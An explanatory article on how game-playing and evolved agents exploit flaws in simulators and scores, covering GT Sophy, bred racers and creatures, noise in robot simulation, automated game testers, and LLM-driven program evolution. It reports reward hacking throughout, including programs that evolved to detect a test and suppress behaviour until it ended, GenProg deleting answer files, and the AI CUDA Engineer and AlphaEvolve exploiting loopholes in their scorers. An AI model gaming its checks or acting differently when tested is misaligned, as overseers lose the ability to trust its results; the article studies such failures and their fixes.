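On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. The agents led 40 points to 38 before the last race, at Sarthe, which counted double. The humans took first, second, fifth and seventh there and won the event 86 to 70.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults. One car spun off because its agent used separate networks for driving alone and for driving in traffic. The agent switched to the traffic network in the middle of a bend, which the car had entered too fast for that network to handle. The team replaced the two networks with a single, deeper one.

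The agents also drove too slowly when a rival was about 40 to 80 metres ahead. They had rarely encountered this situation in training, and they relied too heavily on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. The team removed that input, added practice at catching up, and wrote a test for unnecessary slowing.

On the last lap, one agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him pass it. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up after it passed them, so it had little experience of defending its position. The team trained better opponents and added a test for timid braking.

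These faults came from gaps in the agent's experience and earned it no extra reward. They were easier to repair than a loophole because fixing them increased the agent's reward and improved its results. In the rematch 111 days later, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52. The collision terms had made its driving acceptable but had not eliminated fouls. At Sarthe it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

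### GT Sophy as an ordinary opponent

Sony has since turned the agent, Sophy, into a computer opponent in Gran Turismo 7. PlayStation Blog announced it in November 2023 for the game's Quick Race mode, on the PlayStation 5 only. Version 2.1 became available in Custom Race in 2025, according to PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 update 1.57 available today*. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Update 1.61 available today* reports that a later update added Sophy to the High-Speed Ring circuit.

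According to GTPlanet (2025), Sony released the game's first paid expansion, the Power Pack, for the PlayStation 5 on 4 December 2025. PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4* describes 50 races in 20 categories, including 24-hour races, all against Sophy 3.0. The pack costs $29.99. The announcement advertises realistic close racing but does not describe the reward terms, so it is unclear how much of the 2021 scoring remains.

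### One total or a signal at every step

A genetic algorithm usually scores each run with a single total, while reinforcement learning uses a signal at each step, so it is likely to find different exploits. Neither OpenAI nor Sony also tried a genetic algorithm on the same task in these projects, so this comparison is based on how the methods work rather than on an experiment.

Suppose a driver bred by a genetic algorithm gains five metres by bouncing off a wall at the third bend and loses eight through an unrelated mistake at the seventh. Its total distance is lower than its parent's, so the algorithm may discard the bounce along with the mistake. A reinforcement-learning agent receives extra reward just after the bounce, so it can learn to repeat it while correcting the mistake. It can therefore learn small exploits that a genetic algorithm might lose by scoring only the total.

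But a genetic algorithm has an advantage with exploits whose reward comes late, such as the shortcut in Jet Moto. On the square course from the earlier example, a bike at 20 metres per second takes 12.5 seconds to drive the 250 metres between checkpoints, or about 8.8 seconds if it cuts across. Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent gets no reward during the cut, then the reward for all 250 metres when it reaches the checkpoint. The table compares the discounted reward for cutting across once and then driving normally with the discounted reward for staying on the road throughout.

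| Discount factor per tenth of a second | Stays on the road | Takes the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.982 (Fuchs and colleagues, one car) | 111 | 72 |
| 0.9896 (Wurman and colleagues) | 192 | 175 |
| 0.995 | 400 | 417 |

With either of the discount factors from Gran Turismo, the agent would stay on the road even if nothing else prevented the shortcut, but with a slightly higher one it would take the shortcut. A genetic algorithm that scored the distance at the end of the run would always favour the shortcut.

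Discounting can also favor an action whose immediate reward is smaller than its later penalty, which is why the cars in Gran Turismo ground along the walls. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* saw a similar weakness in GT Sophy's passing. In one race, three of the agents ran close together and fell behind the other cars. The referee attributed this to a passing reward that covered too short a time, because experienced drivers often follow a rival for a while to catch the cars ahead.

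A developer can reduce this effect by raising the discount factor, but that makes it harder to tell which action led to the reward. In the extreme case, the agent gets little more information than a genetic algorithm does. According to a draft that a referee quotes in the *Peer Review File*, an agent given a constant penalty for every time step, which amounts to minimising lap time, did not learn to complete the track.

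A genetic algorithm can score drivers directly on lap time once some of them finish, as Shichel and Sipper's did in RARS. Reinforcement learning depends more on substitute rewards, such as those for progress and passing, and each one adds a way for the score to differ from what the developer wants.

However, the signal at each step makes exploits easier to fix. When a car touches a wall, the penalty arrives immediately, so the agent can connect it to the steering and braking just before. A bred driver gets only a total score, which doesn't distinguish ten wall contacts from a slow lap that loses as many points. The genetic algorithm can still remove drivers that hit walls, but it needs many more trials to find changes that prevent contact.

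Rules about a whole run suit genetic algorithms better than reinforcement learning. Taylor and Massey could discard any creature that caused too many physics warnings, and an organiser could give no points for a game that ended in a crash. Such rules also work in reinforcement learning, but an agent learns little about what to change from a single result at the end of a long game.

Sony's developers saved thousands of versions of GT Sophy at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. A program filtered these by lap time, collisions and time off course, and the remaining versions took further driving tests. A committee then reviewed the results and videos. The best candidates raced one another and finally the test drivers at Polyphony Digital.

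People make the final selection among the agents, but the selected agents are not bred to produce new ones. One referee listed this human selection among the many kinds of human guidance that made the result less impressive as a demonstration of learning. It is a considerable advantage for a studio that wants a believable opponent, because a test driver can reject an agent for behaviour that no reward term covers.

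## The fixes compared

Developers dealt with exploits by repairing the simulator, changing the score, limiting what a candidate can do, or changing the conditions of the trial. Some left the exploit in place. In the table, the agents in Trackmania, hide-and-seek and Gran Turismo come from reinforcement learning, and the others were bred. "None recorded" is weak evidence that a fix worked, because hardly any of these developers describe breeding again to look for a way round it.

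| System | Score used | Exploit | Where the gap lay | Fix | Further exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex car with only a clock | Aim points reached | Bounced off walls | Fitness function (same start every time) | Random starts | None recorded |
| Essex car with track coordinates | Aim points reached | Got credit through a wall | Fitness function | None reported | – |
| Jet Moto | Lead over the other bikes | Drove through a hole in a wall | Boundary and fitness function | Developer dropped the method | – |
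| Trackmania | Progress, plus a bonus for slides | Snaked down the straights | Reward | Removed the bonus | None recorded |
| Sims's walkers | Average speed | Fell over | Fitness function | Settling time | Yes, falling still helped in the cube contest |
| Sims's swimmers | Swimming speed | Twitched to gain energy | Simulator | More accurate physics | None recorded |
| Sims's jumpers | Jumping | Knocked their own corners together | Simulator | Patched collision code | None recorded |
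| Soft robots | Distance | Sank into the floor and vibrated | Simulator | Damping, minimum size, new time step rule | None recorded |
| Krcah's jumpers | Height of centre of gravity | Grew into towers | Fitness function | Tracked the lowest block instead | Yes, poles that turned over |
| NERO | Player's sliders | Walked up walls | Simulator | Repair, details unpublished | None recorded |
| Five-in-a-row | Games won | Crashed rivals with a distant move | Boundary | None reported | – |
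| Rise of Atlantis, troops | Surviving matches | Crashed the game | Simulator | Not described | Yes, other ways to crash it |
| Rise of Atlantis, grain | Surviving matches | Sold unlimited grain | Simulator | Changed the minimum price | None recorded |
| Q*bert | Game score | Collected points without progressing | Simulator | None | – |
| Hide-and-seek, surfing | Seeing the hiders | Rode on boxes | Simulator | None reported | – |
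| Hide-and-seek, running away | Staying out of sight | Left the arena | Boundary | Penalty for leaving | None recorded |
| Gran Turismo, solo | Progress | Ground along walls | Reward | Penalty growing with speed squared | None recorded |
| GT Sophy | Progress, passing and blame for collisions | Hit rivals without blame | Reward | Rewrote the blame rules | Yes, until every collision cost points |
| Carbon search | Low energy | Put all atoms at one point | Simulator | Patched the energy model | Yes, broke another physical law |

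Developers are known to have made a change in 13 of these 19 cases, and a further exploit followed in four of the 13. Another recorded exploit followed one of the six repairs to a simulator and three of the seven changes to a score or a trial. These numbers are too small to show that repairing the simulator is safer. The published accounts of Sims's jumpers and of NERO also give few details of the repair, so a later exploit could easily have gone unmentioned.

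### Repairing the simulator

A good repair to the simulator stops the exploit without affecting anyone who plays normally, and it leaves the developer no penalty to tune. In Rise of Atlantis, changing one number ended the grain trade. But a repair can require much more computation. Shortening the time step enough to simulate Sims's fast-twitching parts as accurately as slow ones would have taken a hundred times as many steps. The developer also needs access to the code, which the researchers working on Q*bert did not have.

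A repair removes only the fault that the search has already found. If exploiting another fault in the simulator scores slightly lower, that exploit now scores highest. This seems to have happened in William Punch's carbon search, where the patched energy model allowed a result that broke a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists had hoped to find a new structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but gave up after this second failure.

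Their decision is understandable because the search returned only its best-scoring arrangements, so nobody could tell whether the model had one fault left or many. Another option was to reject every arrangement outside the range in which the physicists had checked the model. Taylor and Massey did something similar when they ended the trial of any creature that caused too many physics warnings. Limiting the search this way would have protected against unknown faults outside the checked range, but it would also have excluded any real discovery there, and the physicists were looking for something new.

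A simulator can also spoil a breeding experiment without giving any candidate an exploit. In 2016, two WPI students built a game in which players breed fighting robots (Kachmar and Terletskyy, 2016, *Using genetic algorithms as a core gameplay mechanic*). Five slightly different versions of the player's robot each fought a copy of the same enemy, and the genetic algorithm bred the next five from the results. But the physics engine could not properly handle two robots pushing against each other at close range, so the same fight could end differently each time, and a robot's fitness depended partly on luck.

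Suppose a strong robot beats the enemy in 70 per cent of fights and a weak one in 40 per cent. If each fights once, the strong robot gets the better result in only 42 per cent of comparisons, the two tie in 46 per cent, and the weak robot does better in 12 per cent. With three fights each, the strong robot comes out ahead in about 65 per cent of comparisons, but every generation takes three times as long. Kachmar and Terletskyy could not let generations take that long, because players were waiting for the result.

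The developers first replaced the wheel under each robot with a moving board fixed firmly to its body. They also made each robot build up speed and slide into its enemy without applying any force during the collision. If both robots survived, they separated and charged again. This greatly reduced the randomness and made the fights more interesting to watch, but it was not enough.

The developers finally switched from fighting to racing. Cars in a race can still bump into each other, but the result depends much less on how the engine computes the contact. With the new models and tracks, the same starting conditions produced exactly the same outcome. The switch solved the problem by removing the fighting, which depended on the faulty physics, but it also meant abandoning the original idea.

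### Changing the score

A new score is often the easiest fix, since it may need only one line of code and works even if the developer cannot change the game. But the new score may have its own loophole. Krcah's second way of measuring a jump gave no points to a motionless tower, but it rewarded a long pole for turning over.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that such gaps are hard to foresee because experts see no need for the score to rule out solutions that seem ridiculous. In one of their examples, Christian Gagné and colleagues bred designs for optical lenses. The resulting design performed twice as well as two kinds that earlier work had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

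The developer can look for some of these gaps before running anything by working out what a few lazy or absurd candidates would score. For a racing game, these could include a parked car, a car that drives in circles and a car that leans on the wall at full speed. The speed-squared penalty in Gran Turismo does well on this check if it is large enough. The check takes a few minutes but covers only the candidates the developer thinks of.

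### Limiting actions or bodies

A limit rules out a behaviour completely, however well it would score. A board with edges would have stopped the far-away move in five-in-a-row, and a maximum thickness would have ruled out the absurd lens. Limits are also easy to check in code. But they can also exclude good candidates, as the minimum size for soft robots excluded small robots that moved legitimately.

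A limit can also fail if it applies to the wrong quantity. GenProg, a system that breeds repairs for faulty software, sometimes produced programs that ran too long, so its users capped the processor time a program could use. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. These used no processor time, so they never reached the cap. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

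Kachmar and Terletskyy saw a harmless version of this in one of their racing prototypes. The cars were clusters of connected wheels that could turn upside down and keep driving on other wheels. To make the task harder, the students gave each car 15 wheels and switched off five. Some cars evolved with the dead wheels inside the cluster and only working wheels on the outside. The change limited the number of working wheels but not their position. A developer who wanted slower cars would have had to limit speed directly.

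### Varying the trial

A developer can also keep the game and the scoring the same but change the conditions under which candidates earn their scores. Sims did this when he gave his walkers time to settle. In the Essex experiments, Togelius and Lucas measured the effect of varying the start. They bred each kind of driver both with a fixed start and with a random starting position and an angle of up to 30 degrees either way. The table gives the average score of the best drivers from ten runs.

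| Information the driver had | Fixed start | Random start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 2.72 | 0.17 | −94% |
| Track coordinates | 2.94 | 1.84 | −37% |
| Speed and direction of next aim point | 11.76 | 7.02 | −40% |
| Speed and distance to walls | 10.97 | 11.33 | +3% |
| Speed, walls and aim point | 13.59 | 12.4 | −9% |

The clock-driven cars lost almost everything, since their rebounds no longer worked. The best design lost little, which Togelius and Lucas attribute to cars slowing down in corners. The researchers averaged three trials for each score under the random regime. A run with one trial per driver took 4 minutes and 22 seconds on a laptop of the time, so three trials would have taken about 13 minutes, a small increase for removing a whole group of exploits.

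Random starts do not correct a faulty score, however. The car that got credit through the wall of the box could have done so from any start within reach of the box. The Jet Moto bikes could also have reached the hole in the wall from many starting positions, since the hole stayed in the same place. Faults like these require the developer to vary the track as well.

Breeding a driver on several tracks doesn't have to make it mediocre. Togelius and Lucas (2006), in *Evolving robust and specialized car racing skills*, report that they could reliably develop a driver that was good on many tracks into a specialist for one. A developer could therefore breed for general skill first and specialise later, though the specialist could again learn to exploit a fault on its own track. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (2023) shows a similar problem with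 bodies, where a controller bred for one version of a simulated two-legged walker copes poorly with other versions.

Candidates can also evolve to behave differently when tested. According to Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria bred simple self-copying programs, which could speed up by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to recognise it and stop copying themselves until it ended.

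Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied just as they did in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability p, it avoids the task during the test with probability 1 − p and performs it afterwards with probability p. The chance of both is p × (1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, when a quarter of such mutants pass the test and then copy themselves faster. Ten independent tests lower the best possible chance to about 3.5 per cent, but no number of tests reduces it to zero. Ofria finally replaced the separate test by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

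### Noise at the right level

Adding noise to a simulator can stop candidates from relying on details that the simulator gets wrong. Game developers have rarely measured how well this works, but robotics researchers have, because they can copy a bred controller onto a real robot and see whether it still works. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They bred neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp. For each task, they made five runs without noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice as much. They then scored, out of ten, how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

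| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave the marks themselves and did only five runs per condition, but the pattern is the same for both tasks. The behavior of individual robots explains the pattern. For example, one network bred without noise circled the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never that exact, so it drifted off course. It then hit objects because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

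Networks could also exploit too much noise. One network bred with double noise steered towards the lamp using two sensors, one on each side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reaching each sensor was too weak to drive it forwards. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot advanced. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, approached very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

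Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the noise had helped this network because it was present in every trial. A candidate can learn to use any feature that is reliably present, including randomness. He therefore recommended changing the simulator itself between trials. The developer decides which parts of the simulation a candidate needs for the task and varies those slightly, so that the candidate can tolerate small errors. The developer should vary all the other parts so much that relying on them does not help.

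Jakobi tested this on a harder task. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and had no junction. The simulated robot drove down one straight corridor, then jumped to the middle of another, facing its wall. In a real maze, the opening of the first corridor would have been behind the robot, but the simulator had a continuous wall there. So Jakobi made the sensor readings for that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in some, and random in others. A network could do well in all ten of its trials only by ignoring those readings.

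He also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres, the robot's starting angle, and how the wheels and sensors responded. Breeding took about four hours on a workstation, and he estimated that the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. He then ran one of the resulting networks on the real robot 60 times, and it turned the right way every time. A third of these runs were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

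This is strong evidence for one network on one task. Jakobi warns that too much variation can prevent good candidates from evolving at all, but *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2022) measured the effect of varying a robot's starting state and sensor noise, and found that evolution could tolerate variations with a very high impact. Identifying what to vary is harder. Jakobi knew that his junction was false, but the NERO team did not know about the bug in their walls.

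A game developer could apply the method by varying the time step, the force that pushes overlapping objects apart, or the exact position of each wall. A creature that gained energy from one time step would then do badly at others. Having to cope with small differences that players might never see would probably also make opponents slower, as the Essex cars were in corners.

The choice of winner also depends on how the developer combines the trial scores. Suppose an honest driver scores 10 in every trial, while an exploiting driver scores 100 in two trials out of ten and nothing in the rest. The exploiting driver wins if the developer uses the average, 20 to 10, but loses if the developer uses the median, 0 to 10. In Jakobi's maze, a run could earn only a limited number of points, so occasional luck could not make up for repeated failure. Q*bert's score had no such limit, and one network got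 its huge average from the minority of games in which it used an exploit. Its median would have been only a few thousand. But a median needs several trials per candidate, and the Freiburg team gave each child only one game.

### Watching before trusting a score

In several of these cases, someone discovered the exploit by looking at what the candidate did, as Krcah did with his falling poles. Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience with a search that inferred the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Lehman and colleagues report that the layouts scored very highly on a standard measure, but a specialist who looked at them saw chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody experienced with such data would accept.

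Watching replays takes little time if the developer chooses which ones to watch. If a replay lasts ten seconds, watching all 10,000 trials of an Essex run takes about 28 hours, while watching the best driver of each generation takes 17 minutes. A sudden jump in the score is a good reason to watch more. Robert Feldt became suspicious of his aircraft brakes because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, when he had expected them to take many generations. GenProg's users caught the program that deleted its answer files after a sudden run of perfect scores prompted them to look.

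However, a replay does not always reveal the cause. The soft robots' legitimate "Jitter" gait looks much like the vibration they had exploited. Kachmar and Terletskyy had a related problem with their clusters of wheels, because players said all the cars looked alike even though the students could see differences. For physics faults, a graph of the creature's total energy would be more useful than a video, since a body without working muscles should never gain energy.

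Watching also does not stop the exploit. It shows the developer that one of the other changes is needed, and somebody has to watch again after that change.

### Exploit-seeking agents as game testers

Several developers who found an exploit saw that the same method could test software. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt's work on the aircraft brakes led him to theories about using evolution to find bugs, which others later recognised as important early work in search-based software engineering. Togelius and Lucas suggested something similar for racing games, and Salge and colleagues used the idea in Rise of Atlantis. Barnson doubted that such a search would be thorough.

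Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) used data from NetEase, a large Chinese games company, to analyse 1,349 bugs from four commercial games. They also built Wuji, a testing system that combines evolution with reinforcement learning. Wuji selects for both progress and exploration, because an agent that only tries to win keeps repeating what works, and one that only explores may never get far into the game. It found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers later confirmed.

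Finding three new bugs shows that the method can work, but not how many bugs it misses. *GBGallery* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured this by putting 76 real, previously fixed bugs back into five NetEase games. It gave Wuji, three reinforcement-learning testers and a program that acted at random 12 hours each per game, and repeated every test five times. On average, Wuji found about 18 of the bugs (23.2 per cent), while random play found about 11 (15 per cent).

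Much of Wuji's advantage may come from exploration rather than evolution. One reinforcement-learning tester found 16.6 per cent of the bugs. When the researchers also rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar situations, it found 22.6 per cent, less than half a bug fewer than Wuji. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evolution, but it gives little reason to think this work requires a genetic algorithm.

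All five methods together missed 36 of the 76 bugs, nearly half.

| Type of bug | Number planted | Wuji's average | Missed by every method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 | 22% | 4 |
| Game gets stuck | 7 | 20% | 3 |
| Game logic | 39 | 25% | 18 |
| Game balance | 15 | 15% | 9 |
| Display | 5 | 40% | 2 |

Learning agents missed some bugs because the reward led them away from those bugs, which supports Barnson's doubt. In a tower defence game, two bugs appeared only when a player destroyed all of their own towers. The agents earned reward for building towers and lost it for destroying them, so only random play found these bugs. Another bug required a tower of the highest level, but the agents could win with either many cheap towers or a few advanced ones, and they settled on the cheap ones.

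Other bugs appeared only in situations that the game's own characters avoided. In a basketball game, some bugs required a player to try a special shot while colliding with a defender, but the computer's defenders kept away to avoid fouls. In a tank game, a healing skill also healed enemies within a short range, but tanks that got that close to an enemy were usually destroyed before the bug could appear. Li and colleagues tried longer tests and saw little change after 12 hours, so more time would probably not have helped much.

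The measured rates may also be too favourable for a game with unknown bugs. A tester needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding that something has gone wrong. A crash is easy to recognise, but an automatic tester can drive through a wall without detecting that the wall should have stopped it. Li and colleagues could write checks for the specific bugs they had planted, whereas a developer looking for unknown bugs has to write more general ones, such as a maximum health or a minimum time for completing a task.

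Bred opponents partly avoid this problem, because an exploit that helps them win shows up as a high score. Barnson found the hole by watching the Jet Moto bikes, without needing a rule about walls. The bikes would not have found a hole that slowed them down, though a player would still consider it a bug. Testers with oracles can find faults that don't help anyone win, so the two approaches complement each other.

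Game companies have continued to use learning agents. The American publisher EA describes a testing system in which users define a reward and agents then explore the game and exploit its mechanics. EA reports that this covers more of the game and can reveal exploits as well as bugs. The choice of reward matters here too, as the undiscovered tower bugs show.

More recent work uses language models as testers. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) presents TITAN, a system that draws on a game's documents, recommends actions and reviews its own earlier steps. Its developers tested it on 20 tasks, some more than 20 steps long, in two large commercial online games, and Wuji was one of the comparisons. A language model and a person together judge whether a function of the game has failed, which could make it easier to recognise bugs that don't affect the score. But a tester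 that follows the documents may, like a human tester, be unlikely to starve a hero or wiggle against a wall for minutes at a time.

### Evolution with language models

Evolutionary search with language models still exploits flaws in its scorer. A model writes and alters candidate programs, and an automatic scorer selects which ones to keep. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which bred programs to run faster on graphics chips. Outside users soon noticed that some of the gains were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the scoring code to avoid the correctness check. Later that year, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind, to 67 mathematical problems. They also saw it exploit loopholes in their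 scorers, such as inexact numerical checks. As with games, the fix is to make the scorer stricter and have someone examine the winning candidates.
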